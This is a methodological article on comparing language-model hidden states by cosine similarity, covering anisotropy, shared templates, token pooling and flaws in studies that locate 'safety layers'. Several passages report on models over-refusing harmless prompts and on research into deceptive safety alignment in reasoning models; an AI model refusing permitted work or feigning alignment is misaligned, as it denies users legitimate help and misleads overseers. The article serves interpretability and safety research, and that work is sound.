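# Comparing language-model hidden states by cosine similarity when prompts share a template

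## Hidden states, cosine similarity and shared templates

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers use it to compare the vectors a language model computes internally while processing different prompts. They usually infer that the model processed two prompts similarly if the vectors point the same way, but this inference is unsafe when the prompts share most of their text. Such prompts tend to give similarities close to 1 regardless of their other differences, and a real difference may appear only in the third or fourth decimal place.

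Two hidden states (a model's internal vectors) can look interchangeable when read directly and still differ in the one respect a researcher cares about. Suppose the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" produce hidden states at the final word with a cosine similarity of 0.99 at every layer. The model presumably still treats the prompts differently, since one is about food and the other about an animal. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, examined this pair in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, using the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into the words it favours as a continuation. At intermediate layers, both prompts gave the same common words, such as "not" and "more". Tuomi then subtracted one prompt's hidden state from the other's and converted the difference. Food words ("fried", "crispy", "delicious") appeared from layer 8 onward, and the reverse subtraction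 gave words like "grooming" and "Bark".

The same thing happens with larger sets of prompts. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters conversations involving 30 different personas, and measured how well the models' internal vectors identified the persona. A classifier based on cosine similarity to neighbouring examples had AUCs of 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the same vectors, had AUCs of 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80. The gap was much smaller for single sentences sorted by sentiment, so cosine similarity does not always miss this much. Still, a high cosine similarity is weak evidence that a model's vectors don't distinguish between prompts.

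### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Sun and colleagues used, that vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this case. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP step (a small feed-forward network), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update, and the model adds it to what is already there:

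vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) uses the input "October was cold" as an example. The first position belongs to the token "October" at every layer, but its vector changes from layer to layer. For one pair of prompts and one token position, a 32-layer model therefore yields 32 pairs of hidden states to compare. In models that generate text from left to right, attention reaches only the current token and earlier ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the entire prompt.

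### What the cosine formula measures

For two vectors u and v, the formula is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. To get the dot product, we multiply the matching coordinates and add up the results. With u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 2), the dot product is 4 and each length is √5, so the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. Changing a vector's length without changing its direction doesn't affect the similarity. For example, doubling u to (4, 2) doubles both the dot product and the product of the lengths, so the similarity is still 0.8.

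Cosine similarity depends on the position of the origin. The points (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a similarity of 0.8. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (12, 11) and (11, 12), which are exactly as far apart as before, but their similarity is 264/265, or about 0.996. Subtracting the original points' midpoint from each instead gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a similarity of −1. The origin of a model's hidden space isn't guaranteed to be a meaningful reference point, and most of the difficulties in comparing hidden states by cosine similarity follow from that.

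### Three comparisons with one name

Papers report "hidden-state cosine similarity" for at least three different comparisons, and a value of 0.9 means something different in each.

One comparison is between prompts at a single layer, as in the hot dog case. *LinguaMap* (2026) gives a model the same prompt in English and in another language, averages the hidden states over each prompt's tokens, and compares the averages layer by layer to find where they diverge. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) keeps the question fixed and changes the instructions. It computes the cosine between the question's hidden states under an evaluation prompt and a training prompt, then averages over many questions. A shared template distorts comparisons between prompts the most, and they are the main concern here.

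Cosine similarity can also compare the hidden states of successive layers for a single prompt. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, a similarity near 1 means that the layer changed the direction of the sum very little. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classes late layers whose similarity exceeds 95% as "idle". Because this measure compares layers within one prompt, it does not show whether two prompts differ.

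Researchers also compare estimated directions, such as the difference between the mean hidden states of two groups, or the direction a probe has learned. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones under five prompt conditions. The directions learned with explicit instructions were very similar to one another despite different wording, but mostly had low similarity to the direction learned with no instruction. In Tuomi's experiments, the hot-minus-cold difference at layer 20 had a similarity of 0.85 with the same difference measured after a longer lead-in. Changing "The" to "the" in only one of the two short prompts lowered the similarity to 0.64. The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so 0.85 is strong agreement.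 Raw hidden states from unrelated texts could have a higher similarity than that.

### Splitting a hidden state into m, g and e

A shared template is the wording, formatting and scenario text that all the compared prompts have in common. Imagine 200 prompts that make the same request for medical advice in the same format. Half say that the person asking is a doctor and half say a patient, while names and ages vary from prompt to prompt. The hidden state at the last token then has a part that is the same for all 200 prompts, a part that goes with "doctor" or with "patient", and a part that belongs to the individual prompt. These are the shared component, the group offset and the prompt-specific remainder. For prompt i in group A, at a fixed layer and token position,

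h_i = m + g_A + e_i

and for a prompt in group B, g_B takes the place of g_A. With groups of equal size, a researcher can estimate m as the mean of all the hidden states and g_A as the mean of group A minus m. Whatever is left over for each prompt is e_i. This recipe makes g_A and g_B equal and opposite. One could also take group B's mean as m and assign the whole difference to group A, and the distance between the two group means would be the same.

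The sum always holds because e is defined as the remainder, so it doesn't show that the model computes the three parts separately. The split also depends on which prompts are in the set. If the researcher adds prompts built on a different scenario, the medical scenario's contribution is no longer common to all the prompts and drops out of m. When m is much longer than g and e, it has the same effect as the added tens in the two-dimensional example, and every similarity ends up near 1.

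### Anisotropy

Part of m does not come from the template. Hidden states in most language models point in similar directions even when the texts are unrelated, a property known as anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it in three early models by sampling words at random from different contexts and averaging the cosine similarity between their vectors. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply until any two words had almost perfect similarity in the last layer. Ethayarajh points out that if random words average 0.99, a score of 0.95 for one word in two contexts means that its vectors are less alike than those of two random words.

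Newer models show the same property. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports high similarities between unrelated questions in every model tested, above 0.90 for several Qwen models. In *Bongard* (2026), the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) averaged 0.0051 for answer states that belonged together and 0.0071 for unrelated ones. These correspond to similarities of 0.9949 and 0.9929, a difference of only 0.002.

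Early papers described the vectors as packed into a narrow cone. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) wrote the cosine as a sum with one term per coordinate and found that between one and five coordinates dominated it in all four transformer models they tested. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. These coordinates are far from zero on average. In XLNet's final layer, the largest averaged 180, while the average of all the others was close to 0. A cone of this kind arises mostly because the vectors' mean is far from the origin. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) credit the general form of this explanation to Biś and colleagues (2021), who found that a model's token embeddings spread almost evenly around their own mean and looked alike because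 they shared a shift away from the origin.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, traced the shift to Adam, the optimiser that most developers use to train language models. Their argument concerns the output embeddings, the vectors w_k (one per vocabulary token) that the model multiplies with its final hidden state h to score each possible next token. Each step of plain gradient descent moves the correct token's embedding along +h in proportion to 1 − p_k, where p_k is the probability the model gives to token k, and moves every other embedding along −h in proportion to its own p_k. Since the probabilities sum to 1, these movements cancel, and the mean embedding stays where it started.

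Adam breaks the cancellation because it divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. The Stollenwerks showed that this average is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs, so the embeddings of rare tokens get disproportionately large updates. The updates then no longer sum to zero, and the mean embedding drifts. To test this explanation, they trained models with a modified Adam that uses one common average for all tokens. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this reduced the ratio of the mean embedding's length to the typical embedding's length from 0.82 to 0.03. The reduction was smaller in a larger model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, where the ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.14.

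That is good evidence about embeddings, but an embedding is not a hidden state. Many models reuse the output embeddings as the input lookup table, so the shift enters the residual stream at the input, but thirty or more layers then add to the stream. The most direct evidence that hidden activations have their own shift comes from *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In the activations entering a late feed-forward block of Qwen3-0.6B, nearly every token's vector had a positive similarity with the overall mean, and the mean had a cosine of about 0.99 with the dominant direction of the data. The shift grew during training, and the attention and feed-forward steps amplified it.

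It is less clear whether Adam causes this too. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that changing how Adam handles gradients largely eliminated the extreme coordinates in hidden states, which suggests that the optimiser matters there as well. But Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, observed anisotropy in models that process characters, speech or images, where the argument from rare words applies weakly or not at all. They also found that a transformer block with untrained weights made its inputs slightly more alike. This effect was small, so it hardly accounts for similarities above 0.9, but it is evidence against Adam as the only cause. In several of their models, the degree of anisotropy also did not track the size of the common shift. Someone comparing prompts does not need to know the cause if they measure the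 offset in the model and layer they are using.

### The model's offset and the template's contribution

The shared component m thus has two sources: an offset that the model adds to nearly any text, and the contribution of the particular template. A single similarity score cannot separate them, but changing the prompts can. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) compared final-token hidden states across prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the prompts ended in the same punctuation mark, the average similarity began at 1.0 in the earliest layers and fell to 0.6. Without the punctuation, it began at 0.0 and rose to 0.6. The early values differ because a hidden state at that depth is still little more than the embedding of its own token, and identical tokens have identical embeddings. Both versions reached 0.6 in the late layers, so the punctuation cannot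 explain that similarity. Much of it likely comes from the model's general offset.

Tuomi separated the two sources by subtraction. For the prompt "My grandmother said that the hot dog was", Tuomi subtracted the mean hidden state of 100 ordinary English sentences of the same length. This removes what hidden states share across English prose in general but leaves whatever this sentence frame contributes. At layer 20 the result still read as "not, made, always, too", and food words became prominent only in later layers. Subtracting the hidden state of the matching "cold dog" prompt, which has the same frame, gave "flavor, tasted, addictive" at layer 20.

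## Choosing the pairs, the token position and the pooling

Most comparisons of two groups of prompts follow the same five steps:

1. Collect two groups of prompts, A and B, that differ in the property of interest, such as whether a doctor or a patient is asking.
2. Run every prompt through the model and record one vector per prompt after each layer.
3. Form pairs within group A, pairs within group B, and pairs with one prompt from each group.
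4. At each layer, compute the cosine similarity of every pair and average it separately for the A–A, B–B and A–B pairs.
5. Plot the averages against the layer number.

If the A–B curve drops below the within-group curves at some layer, researchers usually conclude that the model starts to distinguish the groups there. That conclusion depends on the first three steps, because a poor choice of prompts, pairs or tokens can produce a gap between groups that the model treats alike or hide a real difference.

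With 100 prompts in each group, there are 4,950 pairs within each group and 10,000 across the groups. Researchers often sample a few hundred pairs of each type at random, but using all of them takes little compute and avoids sampling noise. The within-group averages have to exclude pairs of a prompt with itself, because their similarity is always 1. If both groups use the same scenarios, each prompt has a counterpart in the other group that differs only in the word "doctor" or "patient". These matched prompts have nearly the same prompt-specific remainder, which makes them more alike than two prompts from the same group usually are. The 100 matched pairs have little effect on an average over all 10,000 cross-group pairs, but an A–B average over matched pairs alone can exceed both within-group averages even when there is a real group offset.

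### The safety-layers method

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) used this kind of comparison to find the layers in which chat models begin to distinguish malicious questions from normal ones. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 100 malicious and 100 normal questions on four chat models. They recorded the last token's vector at every layer and drew random normal–normal and normal–malicious pairs. The cosine similarity curves for the two kinds of pair coincided in the first few layers, but a gap opened quickly in the middle layers and levelled off in the later ones.

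The original researchers used the layers where the gap widens as a first estimate of the "safety layers". To refine it, they multiplied the parameters of a candidate range of layers by a constant and counted how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model refused. Baek, who summarised the paper in slides of the same title, lists the resulting ranges as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 to 11 in gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini.

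Li and colleagues got similar curves with nine other sets of malicious questions, but they could not reproduce the layer ranges. The original code for detecting refusals was not available, so they used keyword matching and GPT-4 as a judge, which may partly explain the failure. The stability of the curves is also less reassuring because the normal questions were the same in all ten runs, so anything unusual about that set would have shown up every time.

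The method measures the gap by converting the similarities into angles and taking the difference between the two curves. This makes small gaps near 1 easier to see but changes the relative size of the gaps. A drop in similarity from 0.99 to 0.98 widens the angle by 3.4 degrees, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 widens it by only 0.7. Average similarity varies with depth, so the angular difference can grow from one layer to the next while the gap in similarity stays the same. Plotting the similarities as well is therefore safer.

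In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison on Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 500 random pairs of each type. The gap again appeared in the middle layers, and they took it as direct evidence for safety layers. However, their normal prompts came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and their malicious ones came from jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. Prompts from such different sources probably also differ in length, style and subject, and any of these differences could cause the gap.

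One way to check for this is to run the same prompts through the model's pretrained version, which has not yet learned to refuse. A difference in subject or style should separate the groups there too. According to Baek, the original safety-layers paper did this for the models that had a pretrained release, and the results suggested that the safety layers emerge during alignment training. Comparing the two versions gives better evidence than the gap in the chat model alone.

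### Why one within-group curve is not enough

Both studies compared the normal–malicious curve only with the normal–normal curve. Without a malicious–malicious curve, a gap between the two may simply reflect that one group is more uniform than the other.

To see why, suppose there is no group offset, so every hidden state is m + e, but the remainders e are longer in group B than in group A. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the remainders of different prompts are roughly perpendicular to one another and to m. The dot product of two hidden states is then about ‖m‖², and the squared length of each is about ‖m‖² + ‖e‖². If a and b are the average squared lengths of the remainders in the two groups, the expected similarities are approximately

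A–A = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + a)

B–B = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + b)

A–B = ‖m‖² / √((‖m‖² + a)(‖m‖² + b))

With ‖m‖² = 100, a = 1 and b = 5, the values are 0.990 for A–A, 0.952 for B–B and 0.971 for A–B. Someone who plots only the A–A and A–B curves will see that A–B is 0.019 lower and may conclude that the model distinguishes between the groups. But A–B is also 0.019 higher than B–B. Neither gap reflects a group offset, because the groups in this example have none.

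The third formula is the geometric mean of the first two, so without an offset, the A–B curve should lie between the within-group curves. An offset that turns the two group means in different directions lowers the A–B curve. The A–B similarity divided by the geometric mean of the other two is approximately the cosine between the group means. If the A–B curve lies below both within-group curves, a difference in uniformity can't explain it. This test can miss a small offset when one group is much more varied, because the A–B curve can still lie between the other two.

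Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026) used the better design in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*. They gave 100 safe and 100 unsafe inputs to models that process both images and text, and measured the angles for safe–safe, unsafe–unsafe and safe–unsafe pairs. They treated a layer as a candidate for safety processing only if the safe–unsafe angle was consistently larger than both within-group angles.

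Their results show why it matters to include both safe–safe and unsafe–unsafe pairs as references. In most language layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, unsafe–unsafe pairs were closer together than safe–safe pairs, so using only unsafe–unsafe pairs as the reference would have shown a larger separation than using only safe–safe pairs. The problem is more serious in the early layers of InternVL2.5-4B's vision encoder, the part that processes the image. There, unsafe–unsafe pairs were furthest apart, followed by safe–unsafe pairs and then safe–safe pairs. Greater variety among the unsafe inputs could therefore explain the gap between safe–unsafe and safe–safe pairs, which would look like separation if safe–safe pairs were the only reference.

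The same problem affects another experiment by Zhang and colleagues. To find out why models refuse some harmless prompts, they compared malicious prompts with three groups: other malicious prompts, harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and normal prompts. The wrongly refused prompts had a higher similarity to the malicious ones than the normal prompts did. This could mean that the model represents them as partly malicious, but by the formulas above, the same ordering would appear if the wrongly refused prompts were just more alike among themselves than normal prompts are. That is plausible, because they are all of one kind while normal instructions can be about anything. A probe that Zhang and colleagues had trained on malicious and normal prompts also tended to class the wrongly refused ones as malicious, which is independent support for the first explanation.

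### Reading the last token or the answer token

The text-only studies above all read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its response. In a chat model, this token is usually part of the template, such as a marker that opens the model's turn. Similarities then start near 1, as they do for prompts that end in the same punctuation mark. Any later drop comes from information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens.

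If the researcher reads the states at a position where the prompts' words differ, such as "doctor" and "patient" or different final words, low similarity in the early layers mostly reflects the words' embeddings and shows little about how the model uses the difference.

In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, hidden states can be compared at the start of the reasoning or at the start of the answer. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested both positions in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, using 100 benign and 100 harmful prompts, with 500 pairs of each type. In the deeper layers, the similarity between benign and harmful prompts was much lower at the start of the answer. They concluded that the models distinguish harmful requests more strongly when answering than when reasoning.

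The similarity curves alone do not establish this. Zhou and colleagues measured harmful–harmful pairs at both positions, but benign–benign pairs only at the start of the reasoning. Benign prompts call for many different answers, so their hidden states may well spread out just before the answer begins. If harmful–harmful similarity stayed at 0.95 while benign–benign similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.70, benign–harmful similarity would fall from 0.95 to about 0.82 even with no offset between the groups.

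In a second analysis, Zhou and colleagues projected the last-layer states onto two dimensions and measured the distance between the centres of the benign and harmful groups. From the reasoning position to the answer position, the distance grew from 18.6 to 49.6 in a Llama-based model, from 8.5 to 59.1 in a Qwen-based one and from 15.2 to 64.1 in GPT-oss-20B. This analysis is more convincing because more variety among the benign prompts would not by itself move the centres apart. However, the researchers reached the answer position by placing the answer tag directly after the reasoning tag, which made the model skip its reasoning. The experiment therefore compares two ways of starting a response and does not show how the hidden states change during actual reasoning.

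Similarity can also depend on what the model is about to write. In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models solve the same mathematics problem several times and compared the last-layer states of the correct solutions. The average similarity was about 0.4 during the reasoning. It rose to 0.84 at the token just before the marker that introduces the final answer, exceeded 0.9 within the answer, and dropped afterwards. The pattern was similar in models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters, and much weaker in earlier layers.

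These were all correct solutions to one problem, so they ended in the same answer. The result means that similarity in the answer region depends heavily on whether the outputs match, not that any two hidden states converge there. Wang and colleagues also found that just before the answer, two correct solutions were closer together than a correct and an incorrect one.

Comparing prompt groups at the answer token can mislead in two ways. If the model answers "yes" to every doctor and "no" to every patient, a gap in similarity may reflect little more than those different answers, which the researcher could have read directly. If it gives everyone the same one-word answer, the similarities may be so high that they hide a difference that was visible at earlier tokens. Reading the last prompt token only reduces the problem, because when the prompt asks for a one-word answer, the hidden state there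 already reflects the upcoming word.

### Averaging over tokens and massive activations

Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt, so the comparison does not depend on a single token position. However, one unusual token can dominate the average.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared pairs of related words. In the left-to-right models, mean pooling over all tokens gave a similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones, because a single token near the start of the input had a vector so large that the others hardly affected the average. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore left out the first position for these models.

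Such tokens carry massive activations, values hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced how they arise. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector has an ordinary size until layer 7. There, the normalisation step before the MLP scales it up far more than the other tokens, and the MLP amplifies it further. The result is added to the residual stream. Later layers only add updates that are small by comparison, so they barely change the token's vector. The vector's direction is also nearly the same for very different inputs.

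Suppose two prompts have ten tokens each, and in both, the first token's vector points the same way and is 500 times as long as each of the others. When each prompt's vectors are averaged, the other nine can turn the average by at most about 1 degree. The two averages are then at most 2.1 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.999 whatever the other tokens are. A massive activation like this distorts only comparisons that include the first token, whereas the dominant coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel found raise the similarity of almost any two tokens.

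Leaving out the first token usually loses no information about how the prompts differ. In a left-to-right model the first token can attend only to itself, so if all the prompts begin with the same token, its hidden state is identical in all of them. The hidden states of all other tokens before the first difference are also identical across prompts. If "doctor" or "patient" is the 151st of 200 tokens, the first 150 hidden states, three quarters of those in the average, carry no information about the difference. A researcher who mean-pools prompts with a shared template should average only from the first differing token onward.

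### How length affects mean-pooled similarity

Mean-pooled similarity depends on the number of tokens even without massive activations. Mitra and Kumar (2026) derived this in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* from a simple model in which each token's hidden state is a shared vector μ plus independent random noise. The noise has standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, so its expected squared length is σ²d.

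Averaging n tokens leaves μ unchanged, but the noise partly cancels, and its expected squared length falls to σ²d/n. The average for a longer text therefore lies closer to μ. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens (m here is a number of tokens, not the shared component), the noise in one average is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the other, so the dot product is about ‖μ‖². Dividing by the two lengths gives

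expected similarity ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

The similarity rises with both m and n, even though the texts have nothing in common except μ. Mitra and Kumar tested this on random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with a shared vector of length 10 and noise of standard deviation 1, so ρ is 4,096/100, or 40.96. Two texts of 100 tokens should have a similarity of 1/1.4096, or about 0.71. If one of them has 333 tokens instead, the similarity should be about 0.79. The similarities they measured followed the formula.

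According to their formula, length matters most when anisotropy is moderate, although they also state that the effect grows with anisotropy. The quantity ρ, which is the noise divided by the shared part, gets smaller as anisotropy increases. All similarities are close to 1 at any length when μ has a very large norm, and close to 0 when μ is close to zero. The table below applies the formula to different degrees of anisotropy, expressed as the average similarity between two single tokens, which is 1/(1 + ρ).

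| Similarity of two single tokens | ρ | 100 and 100 tokens | 100 and 333 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9989 | 0.9993 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9901 | 0.9935 | 0.0034 |
| 0.024 | 40.96 | 0.7094 | 0.7948 | 0.0854 |
| 0.005 | 199 | 0.3344 | 0.4575 | 0.1231 |
| 0.0002 | 4,999 | 0.0196 | 0.0350 | 0.0154 |

The random vectors in the simulation correspond to the third row, so they were far less anisotropic than the hidden states of most language models. If unrelated tokens in a model have a similarity of 0.5 or more, the formula predicts a difference of a few thousandths or less at these lengths. That would be negligible in many studies, but it can matter when prompts share a template, because the real difference between groups may be no larger.

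The effect is also stronger when the average covers only a few tokens, as it will if the researcher leaves out the identical part of the template. If ρ = 1 and the prompts have 5 tokens left to average in group A and 8 in group B, the expected similarities are 0.833 for A–A, 0.889 for B–B and 0.861 for A–B. Group B looks more uniform only because its prompts are longer, and comparing A–B with B–B alone will show a gap of 0.028.

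Mitra and Kumar used 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They calculated how much closer each of the other languages was to Python than to the remaining ones, averaged over the middle layers of four code models. They then tested how well the ratio of the shortest to the longest solution predicted this "Python proximity". Across the four models, length ratio alone explained from 52% of the variance (R² = 0.52) in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 75% in CodeLlama-7B-Python. Adding the depth of the programs' syntax trees and the proportion of shared tokens improved the prediction by at most one percentage point.

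For translated sentences in Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in English–French similarity and 33% in English–German. These associations are substantial, but they do not by themselves show that averaging is the cause, since a translation of very different length may also be freer and differ somewhat in meaning. Mitra and Kumar point out that length explained almost nothing when they used CKA, which compares sets of token vectors without averaging them first. But the mean CKA score for the translations was 0.9997, which left very little variation for length to explain. The formula also doesn't use the length ratio. With ρ = 1, it gives an expected similarity of 0.91 for two 10-token texts and 0.997 for two 300-token texts, although the ratio is 1 in both cases. Regressing similarity on 1/m + 1/n would have been a more direct test.

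Mitra and Kumar also question earlier research that found that models process other languages through English, and other programming languages through Python. They say this research relied on mean-pooled similarity, and that English and Python looked central partly because they need fewer tokens. The formula implies the opposite, because shorter texts have noisier averages and so should look less similar to everything else. In the simulation's setting, the expected similarity is 0.79 between a 100-token text and a 333-token text, and 0.89 between two 333-token texts. If Python solutions are the shortest, averaging should make Python look less central than it is.

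The association in the code data fits this reading. Python proximity was higher when the length ratio was closer to 1, as one would expect if short Python solutions lower the similarity and the effect fades as the lengths become more equal. So length is a problem for mean-pooled comparisons, but it does not explain away the earlier findings in the way that Mitra and Kumar suggest. It is still good practice, as they advise, to report token counts and either match the lengths or average over the same number of tokens in every prompt.

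### What to decide before looking at the results

A model with 32 layers, three possible token positions and two possible within-group references allows 192 comparisons. Some of them are likely to show a gap by chance, and it is easy to justify the choice of that layer or position afterwards.

*RAS* (2026) measures how closely hidden states align with a direction associated with refusal. The researchers chose the scoring layers for Llama, 22 to 30, by inspecting the layer-by-layer curves. They then repeated the analysis on five sets of prompts, and the chosen range lay within the stable region each time. This makes it unlikely that the range was an accident of one prompt set, but a range fixed in advance would have been stronger evidence.

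Cárdenas Piepereit wrote down the success criteria before running each test. In the main experiment, which inserted one model's hidden states into another, only one of three pairs of models met the criterion, and the paper reports all three. Someone comparing groups of prompts can do the same by settling these points beforehand:

- Which prompts belong to each group, where they come from, and how closely the groups match in length, subject and final token.
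- Which pairs to compare. This should include both within-group types, and a rule for twins if the groups share scenarios.
- Which token to read, or which tokens to average and which to leave out.
- Which layer or range of layers will decide the question, and whether to measure the gap in similarity or in degrees.
- What result would count against a difference between the groups.

Researchers often have no good reason to prefer one layer before seeing any data. They can then split the prompts at random, choose the layer and token position on one half, and measure the gap on the other. If the prompts are built from a shared set of scenarios, twin prompts from the same scenario should go into the same half. Otherwise, the second half would contain near-copies of the prompts used to make the choice.

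## How a shared template hides a difference between groups

A researcher can calculate the expected gap in cosine similarity between two groups of prompts by splitting each hidden state into a shared component m, a group offset g and a remainder e. If m is much longer than g and e, the gap is tiny, even when g determines the model's answer.

### Deriving the gap

In this example, groups A and B contain equal numbers of prompts. Each hidden state is m + g + e in group A and m − g + e in group B, where m and g are the same for every prompt and the remainder e is different for each. We assume that m, g and all the remainders are perpendicular to one another, and that the remainders have equal lengths. In the formulas below, m, g and e stand for the lengths of these vectors.

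Perpendicular vectors have a dot product of 0, so every state has the squared length m² + g² + e². For two prompts in the same group, the dot product is m² + g², because they share both the common part and the offset. For prompts in different groups, the offsets point in opposite directions and contribute −g² instead. Dividing by the squared length gives

within-group similarity = (m² + g²) / (m² + g² + e²)

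between-group similarity = (m² − g²) / (m² + g² + e²)

raw gap = 2g² / (m² + g² + e²)

With m = 10, g = 0.5 and e = 1, the squared length is 101.25. The within-group similarity is 100.25/101.25, or 0.9901, and the between-group similarity is 99.75/101.25, or 0.9852, a gap of 0.0049. The corresponding angles are about 8.1 and 9.9 degrees. Subtracting the shared component from every state changes the similarities to +0.2 within groups and −0.2 between them, although the distance between the group means does not change. The table shows the same two groups with shared components of different lengths.

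| Length of m | Within-group similarity | Between-group similarity | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | −0.2000 | 0.4000 |
| 1 | 0.5556 | 0.3333 | 0.2222 |
| 3 | 0.9024 | 0.8537 | 0.0488 |
| 10 | 0.9901 | 0.9852 | 0.0049 |
| 30 | 0.9989 | 0.9983 | 0.0006 |

Once m is the longest part, tripling its length cuts the gap to about a ninth. The gap also scales with the square of the offset g, so halving g cuts the gap to a quarter.

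The ratio of the two cosine distances is 1 + 2g²/e², which is 1.5 in every row of the table. It does not depend on m, so it can help in interpreting published results that report enough decimal places. In *Bongard*, the similarities 0.9949 and 0.9929 look almost the same, but the corresponding distances are 0.0051 and 0.0071, a difference of 39%. After centring, the similarities in that study could be used to match related states from the same encoded text in 72% to 99.6% of cases.

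The length of m depends on the model as well as the template. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found an average similarity of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. With no group offset, the formula gives an m about half as long as e for the Llama and Mistral models and about twice as long as e for the Pythia model. A similarity of 0.99, which is common when prompts share a template, requires an m about ten times as long as e.

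### Why a tiny gap can still matter

The later parts of a model multiply the hidden state by weights rather than comparing angles, so the result can depend on g but not on m. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and the score for "yes" over "no" is the dot product of the hidden state with a weight vector of length 8 that points along g. In the worked example, m and e are perpendicular to this vector and contribute nothing to the score. Group A scores +4 and group B scores −4, so the model answers yes with a probability of 98% for group A and 2% for group B, even though the cosine similarity between the groups is still 0.985. Models rescale a hidden state before multiplying it by these weights, but all the states here have the same length, so this affects both groups equally.

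A probe can use the same direction to tell the groups apart. Real remainders are not exactly perpendicular to g, but in a high-dimensional space each has only a small component along any one direction. If a remainder of length 1 is spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions, its component along g has a standard deviation of about 0.017. The two group means are 1 apart along g, or roughly 60 standard deviations. Even if g had a length of only 0.05, which would give a raw gap of 0.00005, the means would be 6 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them would misclassify about one prompt in 700.

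Real groups are harder to separate than this, because remainders tend to concentrate in far fewer directions and the researcher has to estimate the direction of g from a limited number of prompts. Still, a probe can separate the groups perfectly even when the cosine similarity is 0.99.

### What the assumptions leave out

Real hidden states break each of these assumptions to some degree. The earlier example of groups with unequal remainders showed that a gap can appear without an offset. An offset can also produce no gap, if g points along m instead of at right angles to it. Group A's mean is then 10.5 long and group B's 9.5, and the similarities are 0.9910 within A, 0.9890 within B and 0.9900 between the groups. The between-group similarity is the geometric mean of the other two, as it would be with no offset, because cosine similarity ignores length.

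In the worked example, matched prompts from opposite groups have a similarity of 0.9951 if they share their whole remainder, which is higher than the 0.9901 for unrelated prompts in the same group. The formulas also give every prompt in a group the same offset. If only half the prompts in each group have it, the average offset halves and the gap falls to about a quarter of its size.

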